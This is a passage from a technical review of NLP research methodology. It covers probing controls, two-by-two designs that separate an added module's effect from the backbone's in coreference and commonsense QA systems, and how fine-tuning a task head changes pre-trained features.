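Their main control function replaced each contextual vector with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every sentence. The gain is then the information that comes from context. They tested a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using the best of 50 probes for each estimate. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative. The probes had too little data to extract everything in BERT's vectors, so even these estimates depended on how easy the information was to extract.

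For dependency labels, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in every language and largest in English, at 0.55 bits. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than the baseline, which is the gain divided by the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits. But fastText had already removed 3.48 of those bits, leaving 1.00 for context to explain, and BERT removed more than half of that. This larger fraction is the relevant one for judging whether an encoder provides contextual cues.

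The dispute over controls may also matter less in practice than it seems. According to Belinkov, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. The paper examined the error in the estimated gain, which is small when the probe fits the original and control vectors about equally well.

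Pimentel and colleagues accept that it still makes sense to ask how *easily* a probe can extract the information, but they don't propose a measure of this. Code length is one candidate, since it grows when a probe needs more examples.

### What the vectors add to the word

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer the objection with an example in *Conditional probing*. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decryption adds no information in Pimentel and colleagues' sense, but it makes the information usable, and an encoder may do the same for a sentence.

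They therefore measure usable information, a concept from Xu and colleagues (2020). They first choose a family of probes V, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log p that any probe in V can reach when it predicts the property Y from the representation R. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase when an encoder processes a sentence. The result always depends on V, so a finding with linear probes applies only to what linear probes can read.

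They then address a flaw in the usual comparison with the embedding layer, which subtracts one probe's score from another's. Suppose 90 out of 100 words have only one possible part of speech, and a probe on the embedding layer labels those 90 correctly. Suppose also that a contextual vector represents the part of speech of the other ten words and nothing else. A probe on that vector would score far lower, so subtraction would suggest the vector is worthless, although it supplies exactly the information the embedding layer lacks.

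Conditional probing gives both probes the embedding:

gain = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the word's non-contextual embedding, φ(X) is its contextual vector, and the semicolon means the probe receives them side by side. The other probe receives zeros in place of the contextual vector. The comparison now measures only what the contextual vector adds to the embedding, and doesn't penalize it for leaving out information the embedding already provides. In the example, the gain would be ten words.

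This let them test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about ELMo's second layer, which had lower part-of-speech accuracy than the first but higher selectivity. Ordinary subtraction gave the first layer a gain of 0.20 bits over the embedding layer and the second a gain of 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit had come from losing information about the word itself. On dependency labels, the gap between the layers shrank less, from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

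In RoBERTa, subtracting the embedding baseline's score from each layer's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part of this information not available from the embedding persists into much higher layers. For names and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers.

Of these methods, conditional probing measures contextual information most directly, but it can't distinguish information about how words relate from information about which words are nearby. An untrained encoder could also produce part of the gain. Some of the gain may not involve context at all, since later layers might make a word's own properties easier for a linear probe to extract.

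The formula could be made stricter in at least two ways that Hewitt and colleagues did not try. B could include an unordered list of the words in the sentence, so that the gain would reflect only what the contextual vector adds from their order. A researcher could also compute the gain for an untrained encoder and compare it with the gain for the trained one.

### Test items that need no context

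A probe can also score well because the test set is easy. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing, which labels one or two spans. Many test items also occurred in the training data. For example, if "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test set by memory alone.

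Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that exact memorisation could solve and compared pre-trained encoders with fully random ones on the rest. The table shows BERT-base with a one-hidden-layer probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Dataset | Items removed | Pre-trained, all items | Random, all items | Pre-trained, remaining items | Random, remaining items |
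|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (news) | 97% | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Names (CoNLL 2003) | 87% | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Dependency label (news) | 62% | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Semantic role | 32% | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Real-world relation | 3% | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

The gap between the pre-trained and the random BERT grew from 14 points to 35 on parts of speech, and from 12 to 29 on names. The repeated items had hidden much of the benefit of pre-training, because a probe could solve them with almost any vectors that identify the word.

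How much the wider gap shows depends on what the filter removed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say it removed items that appear in training with only one label. For parts of speech, 97% seems too high for that rule, since Voita and Titov's probe scored only 93.7% without context on the same news data. The filter may instead have removed every item whose word appeared *at least once* in training with the correct label.

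If so, the remaining items are the ones that a probe relying on memorisation gets wrong. That would make the random encoder's fall less surprising. It would also make BERT's 84.3% more impressive, because the probe would be labelling words it had never seen with that label. Context must account for much of BERT's score, though spelling may also help with new words.

Pre-trained encoders did not clearly outperform random ones on every dataset. In one, the task is to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given person or thing, in sentences written to be difficult. This task is closer to a test of contextual cues than most of the others. With a linear probe, BERT scored 48.4% and its random version 49.7%. With a hidden layer added to the probe, BERT reached 59.9% but RoBERTa only 51.6%, compared with about 50% for the random encoders. The probes had fewer than 1,800 training examples, so these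 results may reflect the amount of data more than the encoders.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length is necessary. For simple probes and large datasets, the standard approximation for the cost of describing a probe is

(p / 2) log n

where p is the number of parameters in the probe and n the number of examples. Both are the same for a pre-trained and a random encoder, so they ask what a difference in code length could mean. But this is only one part of the code length. The other part measures how well the probe fits the labels, and this does depend on the vectors. The online code also doesn't use the approximation. Their results give a better reason for doubt, since a simple probe can separate the encoders clearly once the test set contains enough items that require context.

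### Position and surface differences

Two studies from 2026 extend these controls to properties other than word identity. Both use decoders, but the same problems can arise with encoders.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step. They copied single vectors from these solutions into runs where the model had to answer immediately, and trained a linear probe to predict which vectors would lead to the correct answer. Vectors from early in a solution succeeded more often, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting a vector's position in the solution.

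They trained the same probe on two other sets of labels. In the first, every vector at a given position got the same random label, so the probe could succeed only by recognising the position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed any link between a label and its individual vector.

A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama, the real probe averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, while the controls averaged 0.62 with random labels and 0.55 with shuffled ones. Position therefore explains little of the result. For Qwen on one task, causal judgement, the real probe scored only 0.52, slightly below the random-label control.

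Shuffling could also improve control tasks for words. A researcher could shuffle the real tags among all occurrences of "love", keeping the number of noun and verb tags the same. This would address Pimentel and colleagues' objection that control tasks give each word the same label everywhere it occurs.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for test questions a model had already seen in training. The probe compares vectors for suspect questions with vectors for new ones. If the new questions are also more recent, they will differ in topic and vocabulary, and the probe can separate the two sets without detecting any memory of the questions. Braun therefore requires the two sets to be indistinguishable from the text alone, and measures how well surface differences separate them.

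A probe for arguments has the same problem, because arguments and other sentences in Feger and colleagues' datasets differ in vocabulary. A better test would use pairs of sentences that contain the same words, including "should" and "because", but only one sentence in each pair would give a reason for a recommendation.

Subtracting a control also adds the control's error. In four of Braun's tests on models deliberately trained on the test questions, the estimated correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation Braun tested against. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity and the gain over a random encoder are also differences between two estimates, so a small value means little unless the researcher has repeated both measurements.

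## Does an added module do the work, and what does a minimal architecture control?

Researchers attach a probe to an encoder to measure it. Many systems also contain trained modules added to improve the answers, such as a graph network over the words or a second pass over the predictions. When such a system beats an older one, its designers usually credit the new module, but the system often has a newer backbone too.

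Coreference resolution is the task of grouping the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. *Coreference Resolution with Entity Equalization* (Kantor and Globerson, 2019) reported a gain of 3.6 points of F1 from a new module and BERT's vectors together. *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Joshi, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reported a gain of 3.9 points from putting BERT-large into the older system without a new module. BERT could therefore account for the whole 3.6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because Kantor and Globerson froze BERT while Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it.

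### Four systems instead of two

To separate the module from the backbone, a researcher has to train four systems:

| | No module | With module |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker backbone | A | C |
| Stronger backbone | B | D |

Each letter stands for a score. The main effect of the backbone is the average gain from using the stronger one, and the main effect of the module is the average gain from adding it:

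backbone effect = ½[(B − A) + (D − C)]

module effect = ½[(C − A) + (D − B)]

The interaction is the difference between what the module adds to the stronger backbone and what it adds to the weaker one:

interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

Suppose the scores are A = 70, B = 80, C = 76 and D = 81, so the full system scores 11 points higher than the simplest one. If we add the module first, it accounts for 6 of those points and the backbone for 5. If we change the backbone first, it accounts for 10 points and the module for 1. Both calculations are correct, but each part's contribution differs by 5 points between them because the interaction is −5.

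The main effects here are 7.5 points for the backbone and 3.5 for the module, which add up to 11. The 3.5 is the average of the 6 points the module adds to the weaker backbone and the 1 point it adds to the stronger one. Because the module's value depends on the backbone, the main effects don't fairly divide the 11 points between the two parts. Each part has a contribution of its own only when the interaction is zero.

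A negative interaction may mean that the stronger backbone already provides what the module was designed to supply. It can also come from measuring gains in points. A module that halves the errors of any backbone adds 20 points to a system that scores 60 and 10 points to one that scores 80, so the interaction is −10 points even though the relative reduction in errors is the same.

### Higher-order inference in coreference

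The module that Joshi and colleagues kept came from *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* (Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, 2018). A basic coreference system links expressions one pair at a time, and these links can conflict. In one example, a speaker says "I", and a second speaker thanks "you" and then praises "all of you". Linking "I" to "you" is plausible, and so is linking "you" to "all of you", but together the two links put one person and a group in the same cluster.

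Higher-order inference lets the decision about one link depend on the others. The version by Lee and colleagues works as follows:

1. The system gives every span x a vector g*ₓ*, built from the encoder's vectors for its first and last tokens and a weighted average of the tokens inside it.
2. It scores each earlier span y as a possible antecedent, meaning an earlier mention of the same thing. The score is s(x, y) = s_m(x) + s_m(y) + s_c(x, y), where s_m rates whether a span refers to anything and s_c rates whether the two spans match. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities P(y).
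3. The module averages the antecedents' vectors, weighted by these probabilities: a*ₓ* = Σ P(y) g*ᵧ*.
4. It mixes this average into the span's own vector, in proportions that it has learned, and the system repeats step 2 with the result.

After the second pass, the vector for "you" contains something of "I", which should make a link to "all of you" less likely.

*Revealing the Myth of Higher-Order Inference in Coreference Resolution* (Xu and Choi, 2020) tested whether this still helps when the encoder is good. It compared BERT-large with SpanBERT-large, which is the same size but was trained to predict hidden spans instead of scattered tokens. It also tested SpanBERT with four kinds of higher-order inference added. Attended antecedent is the method above. Entity equalization (from Kantor and Globerson) and span clustering both mix a vector for the whole entity into each span's representation.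 Cluster merging builds clusters one span at a time, comparing each new span with the clusters so far. The scores are averages of three coreference measures on OntoNotes, a standard collection of news, conversation and other text.

| System | Mean F1 of five runs | Standard deviation | Difference from SpanBERT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.3 | 0.1 | −2.4 |
| SpanBERT | 79.7 | 0.1 | |
| SpanBERT + attended antecedent | 79.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
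| SpanBERT + entity equalization | 78.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| SpanBERT + span clustering | 79.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| SpanBERT + cluster merging | 79.9 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The better encoder raises the score by 2.4 points, while the best added module raises it by 0.2. The other three modules lower it. The 0.2 gain may be due to chance, because it is only about twice its standard error and is the best of four results.

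The mistake that motivated the module was also rare. On the whole test set, SpanBERT alone produced about 44 clusters that mixed singular and plural pronouns, and only about three of these contained an ambiguous word such as "you". BERT produced about 49, so changing the encoder removed some of them, but none of the four modules lowered the number further.

Xu and Choi cut long documents into pieces of up to 384 tokens for BERT and 512 for SpanBERT. The shorter pieces probably didn't put BERT at a disadvantage, and using the same length for both would have been less fair, since Joshi and colleagues had found that BERT-large scored 77.3 on development data with pieces of 384 tokens and only 73.6 with 512.

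### The missing system

Xu and Choi report A, B and D, but not C (BERT with a module), so we can't calculate the interaction between encoder and module. Perhaps higher-order inference helps a weaker encoder but is redundant with a stronger one.

The original results are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues used ELMo, and their module raised the test score from 72.6 to 73.0 and the development score by 0.8. The same method lowered SpanBERT's score by 0.3, so the benefit seems to have disappeared as encoders improved. But the original gain of 0.4 was already small. In the same series of experiments, changing a few settings, such as the maximum span length, had added 1.9 points.

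A closer substitute for C is available from *SpanBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the encoder. All its coreference systems include attended antecedent, and it gives 77.1 for BERT and 79.6 for SpanBERT. Setting these scores beside the ones without a module gives an approximate version of the full design:

| | No module | Attended antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| SpanBERT | 79.7 | 79.4 to 79.6 |

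The gain from the encoder is 2.4 points without the module and 2.3 to 2.5 with it, so the interaction is close to zero. Because these numbers come from two codebases, a difference of 0.2 between them means little. Still, they suggest the module had already stopped helping with BERT, before SpanBERT existed.

The gain from the encoder also has several sources. SpanBERT pre-trained BERT again with a new implementation that masked and split the text differently and trained for longer. This raised BERT's coreference score from 77.1 to 78.3. Training on one continuous passage at a time, instead of pairs of passages, raised it to 78.8. The new way of predicting spans added only the last 0.8 points. Crediting span prediction with the whole difference between the released BERT and the released SpanBERT is the same mistake as crediting a module with the gain from a new backbone.

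### Switching a module off or training without it

A researcher can test a system without its module by training a new system that never had it or by switching the module off in the finished system. The results can differ because the module also affects what the rest of the system learns.

If D_off is the score of the trained system with its module switched off, the module's total effect splits into two parts:

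D − B = (D − D_off) + (D_off − B)

An added module can change the predictions directly. It can also change what the other parts learn during training, including the backbone if training updates it.

Xu and Choi ran both tests. Switching off the module cost less than 0.2 points on average for every method. For cluster merging the loss was 0.04, so most of its total gain of 0.2 would have come from its influence on training, assuming that the gain is real. With entity equalization the two tests point in opposite directions. Switching it off cost 0.03 points, which suggests that it was harmless and slightly useful. Yet the system trained with it scored 0.8 points below the one trained without it. The damage happened in training, and switching off the module afterwards didn't repair it. (The module itself may not be to blame. To save memory, Xu and Choi limited this system to 300 candidate spans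 per document, which they say may have hurt it.)

When active, the attended antecedent module corrected about 241 wrong links and broke about 241 correct ones, out of nearly 19,000. It therefore changed individual links but made almost no net change to the number of correct ones.

Retraining without the module can make it look less important than it was, because the remaining parts can learn to do its job, as they can when researchers remove the backbone. Switching the module off after training can exaggerate its importance, because the remaining parts may fail only because they were trained with it in place. Neither test shows much benefit from higher-order inference, so that negative result is fairly secure.

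### Graph networks that count

Modules can contribute more when they bring in new information. CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Many systems for it combine RoBERTa-large with ConceptNet, a database of concepts joined by relations such as "causes" or "is part of". For each possible answer, the system retrieves the part of ConceptNet that links the concepts in the question to those in the answer. A graph network then repeatedly updates each concept's vector from those of its neighbours, and the result helps to score the answer. The designers describe this as reasoning over knowledge.

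Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, examined which parts of three of these graph networks were needed. They used a pruning method that adds noise to every weight during training and rewards the network for tolerating more of it. A weight that still works under heavy noise carries little information, so the method sets it to zero. The share of weights left in a layer indicates how much the system needs that layer.

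In all three systems, the layers that processed the concepts' initial vectors kept almost none of their weights, and test accuracy did not fall. The graph networks therefore didn't need information about what the concepts meant. In QA-GNN, the largest of the three, the final scoring layer kept the biggest share of its weights. The layers that encoded each relation's type, and whether the concepts it joined came from the question or the answer, also kept a large share.

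Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler module, the Graph Soft Counter:

1. A small network gives each link in the graph a number between 0 and 1, based only on the type of relation and the types of the two concepts.
2. Each concept adds up the numbers on its links, and each link adds the total of the concept it comes from. The module does this twice, and this step has no trained parameters.
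3. The total that reaches a node standing for the whole question is the graph's score. The system adds it to RoBERTa's score for the answer.

They also tried an even cruder module that counts how often each combination of relation and concept types occurs and feeds the counts to a small network.

| System | Trained parameters in the module | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | none | 68.7 |
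| + KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0 |
| + MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 |
| + QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 |
| + plain counts | not given | 74.1 |
| + Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5 |

The counter raises accuracy by 5.8 points over the language model alone, so this module does contribute. It also does slightly better than QA-GNN with about a thousandth of the parameters. On the official hidden test set, the counter scored 76.2 and QA-GNN 76.1, compared with 72.1 for RoBERTa alone. QA-GNN's additional computation doesn't seem to raise accuracy beyond what counting links can achieve.

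QA-GNN may do more than count, since two systems can reach the same accuracy by different methods. The pruning results make it more likely that QA-GNN only counts, and so does the overlap in answers, which is greater between the counter and the other graph systems than between the counter and systems without a graph. But pruning also involves retraining, so if a layer shrinks to nothing, the system can manage without it, but the original system may still have used it.

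Wang and colleagues tested several modules on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and reported scores for two backbones with and without each module. Without any added module, RoBERTa-large scored 64.8, and the stronger backbone, AristoRoBERTa, a RoBERTa adapted to science exams, scored 78.4.

| Module | Gain with RoBERTa-large | Gain with AristoRoBERTa | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GconAttn | −0.1 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
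| MHGRN | +2.1 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| QA-GNN | +3.0 | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| Graph Soft Counter | +5.5 | +8.3 | +2.7 |

GconAttn, an older module, makes almost no difference to RoBERTa-large but seriously harms the other backbone, so testing on RoBERTa-large alone would have missed the harm. The counter seems to help the stronger backbone more, which would be surprising if better backbones made modules redundant. However, scores on this dataset vary a lot between runs. If each figure is an average of three runs, as QA-GNN's is, the difference in the counter's benefit between the two backbones has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true difference may well be zero.

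The AristoRoBERTa systems received relevant science text with each question and the RoBERTa-large systems did not, so the choice of backbone doesn't account for all of the 13.6-point difference between them.

### Extra structure or extra capacity

An added module also gives the system more trained parameters, which could help regardless of the module's design. Researchers can test whether the design matters by replacing the module with a plain one of similar size.

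Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, did this for graph networks that use grammar. A parser first works out which words in a sentence depend on which, and the graph network passes information along these connections. One layer computes

Q′ = ReLU(ÂQW + b)

where the rows of Q are the token vectors, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W and b are trained. Multiplying by Â mixes each token's vector with those of the words it is connected to. This is the message passing, the only step that uses the parse. Multiplying by W transforms each vector by itself. Without Â, the layer becomes an ordinary feed-forward network that doesn't use the parse. Without W, b and ReLU, only message passing remains.

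They put each version between a frozen encoder and a classifier and ran edge probing on eight tasks. The table shows BERT-base's F1 averaged over the eight tasks, with five runs per task.

| | No message passing | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 62.9 | 61.7 |
| Transformation | 67.4 | 66.6 |

This is another two-by-two design, but it varies the two halves of the module instead of the module and the backbone. The transformation adds 4.7 points on average and message passing subtracts 1.0. The interaction is only 0.4, so it is reasonable here to treat the two effects separately. The whole graph network beats the bare encoder by 3.7 points, which would have looked like good evidence that grammar helps if there had been no feed-forward network as a control.

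Replacing the parses with random graphs lowered the graph network's scores, so the network was using the parse. But for most of these tasks, having no connections worked better than having either real or random ones. On real-world relations, message passing alone improved on the bare encoder by 2.2 points, while the feed-forward network improved on the bare encoder by 7.6.

The gains also depended on the backbone. Zhou and colleagues used a version of the decoder Llama-3-8B that had been converted to read text in both directions. With this backbone, the feed-forward network added 3.1 points, while message passing alone lowered performance by 5.5 points, compared with 1.2 for BERT.

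These gains probably overstate what a module adds in ordinary use, because the encoders were frozen and the transformation was one of the few parts that could adapt to the task. Zhou and colleagues cite a system in which BERT alone, presumably after fine-tuning, scores 91.1 on the same relation dataset, and extra feed-forward layers add 0.2 points.

Adding ConceptNet helped RoBERTa, but adding parses did little for BERT. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) offers an explanation: a graph helps when it contains information that the language model lacks, such as facts from an external database, and pre-trained models have already absorbed most of grammar. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but new structure isn't always enough. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) compared two ways of representing molecules for a large decoder. One used a graph network pre-trained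 on molecules, and the other used TinyBERT, a small text encoder that received only a list of the atoms' descriptions. The graph network had no consistent advantage.

### One method, two backbones, opposite effects

In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) report an interaction larger than either of its component effects. They trained classifiers on product and restaurant reviews and tested them on labelling sentences from financial news as positive or negative. On top of each frozen backbone, they trained an adapter, a small network that ends in the classifier.

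They tested adding domain-adversarial training. A second small network learns to identify which dataset a text came from using the adapter's vectors, and the adapter learns to prevent this. The vectors should then contain only what reviews and financial news have in common. The finished classifier does not include the second network, so that network can affect the score only through training.

The study compared Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B, a general-purpose model built from a decoder, with FinBERT, a BERT model further pre-trained on financial text. The scores are macro F1.

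| Frozen backbone | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| FinBERT | 0.902 | 0.796 |

Adversarial training raises the general model's score by 0.080 and lowers FinBERT's by 0.106. These effects nearly cancel, so the average effect is only −0.013, but the interaction is −0.186. Tran and colleagues explain that FinBERT is good at financial text because it represents such text differently, and adversarial training removes that difference. On film reviews, which resemble the training data, none of the adaptation methods they tried raised any model's score by more than 0.003.

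The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The financial test set has only 93 sentences, and these comparisons used a single random start. Three runs of the largest model, which has eight billion parameters, gave scores with a standard deviation of up to 0.118, which is larger than either of the two effects. The adaptation methods also trained on the test sentences, though without their labels.

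The score of 0.309 is also little evidence about the backbone. A classifier that called every sentence negative would get 0.28 on this test set, so the adapter was probably giving the same answer for nearly every sentence. The eight-billion-parameter model shows how misleading such a score can be. With all the adaptation methods switched on, it scored 0.428 when its adapter was trained on financial news from scratch, and 0.944 when the adapter was trained on film reviews first. The frozen backbone produced the same vectors both times, so they evidently contained the information the task required, and the first adapter failed to use it.

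### What a minimal architecture rules out

A minimal architecture corresponds to the "no module" column of the two-by-two design. For sentence classification, its head is a single linear layer. For coreference, a linear layer cannot produce clusters, so even a minimal system needs small networks to score spans and pairs of spans.

Lai, Bui and Kim (2021), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution Revisited*, built a nearly minimal system on SpanBERT. They left out higher-order inference, features such as the distance between two spans, and one of the pruning steps. The system scored 79.7, against 79.6 for the more complex one. But it had two advantages of its own, because they trained the part that finds candidate expressions separately beforehand and wrote each speaker's name into the text.

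When two backbones have the same minimal architecture, a difference between their scores can't come from an extra module or from one system having more trained parameters on top. The complementary test holds the backbone fixed and changes everything else. Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024), in *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, ran this test on five coreference systems, and most, but not all, of the improvement reported over five years disappeared. The oldest system did best on unfamiliar kinds of text. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) also tuned every system over the same range of settings. The oldest one, by Lee and colleagues, was then competitive with all the newer encoder-based systems. Much of the apparent progress in design was due to better encoders and more careful tuning.

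### What it leaves in

A minimal architecture does not control for shortcuts in the data. The BERT model that relied on the word "not" to judge arguments had a single linear layer as its head, and the encoders that failed to transfer between argument datasets had no graph networks or second inference steps that could explain the failure.

Pooling, which turns several token vectors into one, also remains in a minimal architecture, and it can favour one backbone over another even when both use the same method. Coreference systems build a span's vector partly from its first and last tokens. SpanBERT has an extra pre-training task, predicting the words of a hidden span from the tokens at its edges. This trains the encoder to store information about a span in those edge tokens. In *SpanBERT*, adding the task raised the coreference score from 76.3 to 79.0 on development data, but raised accuracy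 on MNLI, which involves no spans, by only 0.3. Part of the encoder's advantage may come from how well it suits this kind of pooling.

The random start can also affect scores. Xu and Choi published both their best runs and their averages. Their best run with cluster merging scored 80.2, 0.6 above the previous record of 79.6 for this family of systems. Their average with cluster merging was 0.2 higher than their average without a module.

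Tuning can matter as much as the backbone. Joshi and colleagues found that using separate learning rates for BERT and for the parts on top raised scores by 2 to 3 points, about as much as replacing BERT with SpanBERT. A team could therefore find a gain of this size just by tuning its own system carefully and running the older one with default settings. How a team chooses the final version of its model also matters. QA-GNN's published score on OpenBookQA was 70.5, but Wang and colleagues discovered that its developers had picked the best version from each run by its test score. Picking by development data lowers the score to 67.8. This drop of 2.7 points is almost as large as QA-GNN's remaining gain of 3.0 points over RoBERTa.

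Finally, a minimal architecture doesn't show whether the backbone had the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning, which can still change all its weights.

A study that credits a module or a backbone with an improvement should therefore report at least these runs:

1. Both backbones with a minimal architecture, and both with the module.
2. The stronger backbone with a plain feed-forward network of about the same size in place of the module.
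3. The trained system with its module switched off.
4. The minimal architecture with the backbone frozen.
5. All the trained systems on a dataset from another source.

Each system needs several random starts and the same tuning effort, and the version to test should be chosen using development data. This is practical for encoders. Xu and Choi needed about 7 hours to train a system without higher-order inference and 9 to 15 hours to train one with it. At five runs each, the four systems of the basic design would take 160 to 220 hours to train.

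## Does fine-tuning expose pre-trained features or change them?

A good score from a minimal architecture doesn't show what the backbone could do before fine-tuning. Researchers usually call the pieces of information in the backbone's vectors "features". Fine-tuning could expose features that were already there or create new ones.

### How the head changes the backbone

In full fine-tuning, the error at the output reaches the backbone only through the head. Even a single linear layer therefore determines how each labelled example changes the backbone. For a head with scores s = W*h* + b and probabilities p = softmax(s), this follows in three steps:

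1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is L = −log p_c, where c is the correct label. Writing out the softmax gives L = −s_c + log Σ exp(s_k).
2. The derivative of L with respect to each score is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.
3. The score s_k depends on *h* through row k of W. Adding up the rows, each multiplied by its error, gives

∂L/∂*h* = Wᵀ(p − y)

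Training pushes *h* along Wᵀ(y − p). With two labels, this is the error on the correct label times the difference between the two rows of W.

Suppose *h* has only two entries. The first is high when a sentence contains the should-because pattern, and the second is high when the sentence is about plastic. For one argument, *h* = (2, 1). The table shows the push on *h* from three heads, with b set to zero.

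| Head | Row for "argument" | Row for "no argument" | Probability of "argument" | Push on *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.1, −0.3) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.525 | (0.14, −0.24) |
| The same, rows swapped | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.475 | (−0.16, 0.26) |
| Already trained | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.982 | (0.04, 0.00) |

The sentence, label and backbone are the same in every row, but the first random head strengthens the pattern and weakens the topic, while the second does the reverse. Sentences with the other label get a push in the opposite direction, so training starts to separate the two labels along a line set by the head's random starting weights. The trained head makes a smaller error, and its push is about an eighth as long and affects only the useful entry.

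In a real backbone, a training step can't move one sentence's vector alone, because all sentences share the same weights. Each step also updates the head, which gradually aligns with the features that predict the labels. The backbone begins to change before the head has finished aligning.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones on unfamiliar images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that these early changes harm transfer. They prove it for a two-layer linear network, where the first layer is the backbone and the second is the head.

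A small example shows the mechanism. Let the correct output be x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained backbone computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is already correct, and the head multiplies the result by v, which starts at 0. In all the training data, x₂ is 0. If the backbone is frozen, v rises to 1 and the network is correct for every input. In full fine-tuning, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27 if the steps are very small. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training example involves x₂. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones.

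Training v first, with the backbone frozen, brings v to 1, so fine-tuning then has no error to correct and leaves the backbone unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model. They tested this on six image datasets and ten further test sets whose images differ from the training images, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

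| Training | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Frozen backbone | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning did better than the frozen backbone on familiar images and worse overall on shifted ones. It won on two of the ten shifted sets, both designed to resemble the training data closely. The sketch dataset accounts for about a third of the frozen backbone's total lead on shifted images, but the lead is still 5 points without it.

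The evidence that training the head first helps is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why. Under that explanation, fine-tuning shouldn't change the features of unfamiliar inputs at all in the linear case. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the vectors of animal pictures by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a difference of only 11%. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) found no significant difference in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and on the sketch dataset the features of unfamiliar images changed more. Training the head first reduced the movement of the animal pictures' vectors to about a twentieth, so it may help simply because it keeps the whole backbone closer to its pre-trained state.

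None of these experiments used text, so they don't show that freezing the encoder or training the head first would help when a classifier fails to transfer between argument datasets. They do give a reason to try both.

### When to stop training the head

If the pre-trained features are poor, protecting them is a mistake. *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same gradient as above and uses the size of y − p at the start of fine-tuning, which it calls energy, to bound how far the features can move. If the head already predicts every training label with near certainty, there is almost no energy and the backbone hardly adapts. With a random head the energy is high, but the head's weights change quickly at first and push the features in inconsistent directions.

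They therefore suggest stopping somewhere in between. In one test, they trained the head for different numbers of passes through a dataset of flower pictures and then fine-tuned the whole network. When the backbone had been trained on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, accuracy was 77.0% with no head training, 84.9% after 200 passes, and 86.8% at the stopping point that did best on validation data. With a backbone trained on CIFAR-10, a much narrower set of small images, the figures were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%, so 200 passes of head training lowered accuracy by 16.7 points compared with none.

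The second case doesn't fit the energy explanation well. After head training, that network classified only 7% of its training images correctly, so much error remained to drive adaptation. Perhaps the trained head pushed the weak backbone in unhelpful directions. Ren and colleagues tested images and molecular graphs. In every comparison they tabulate, a stopping point chosen on validation data was at least slightly better than both extremes.

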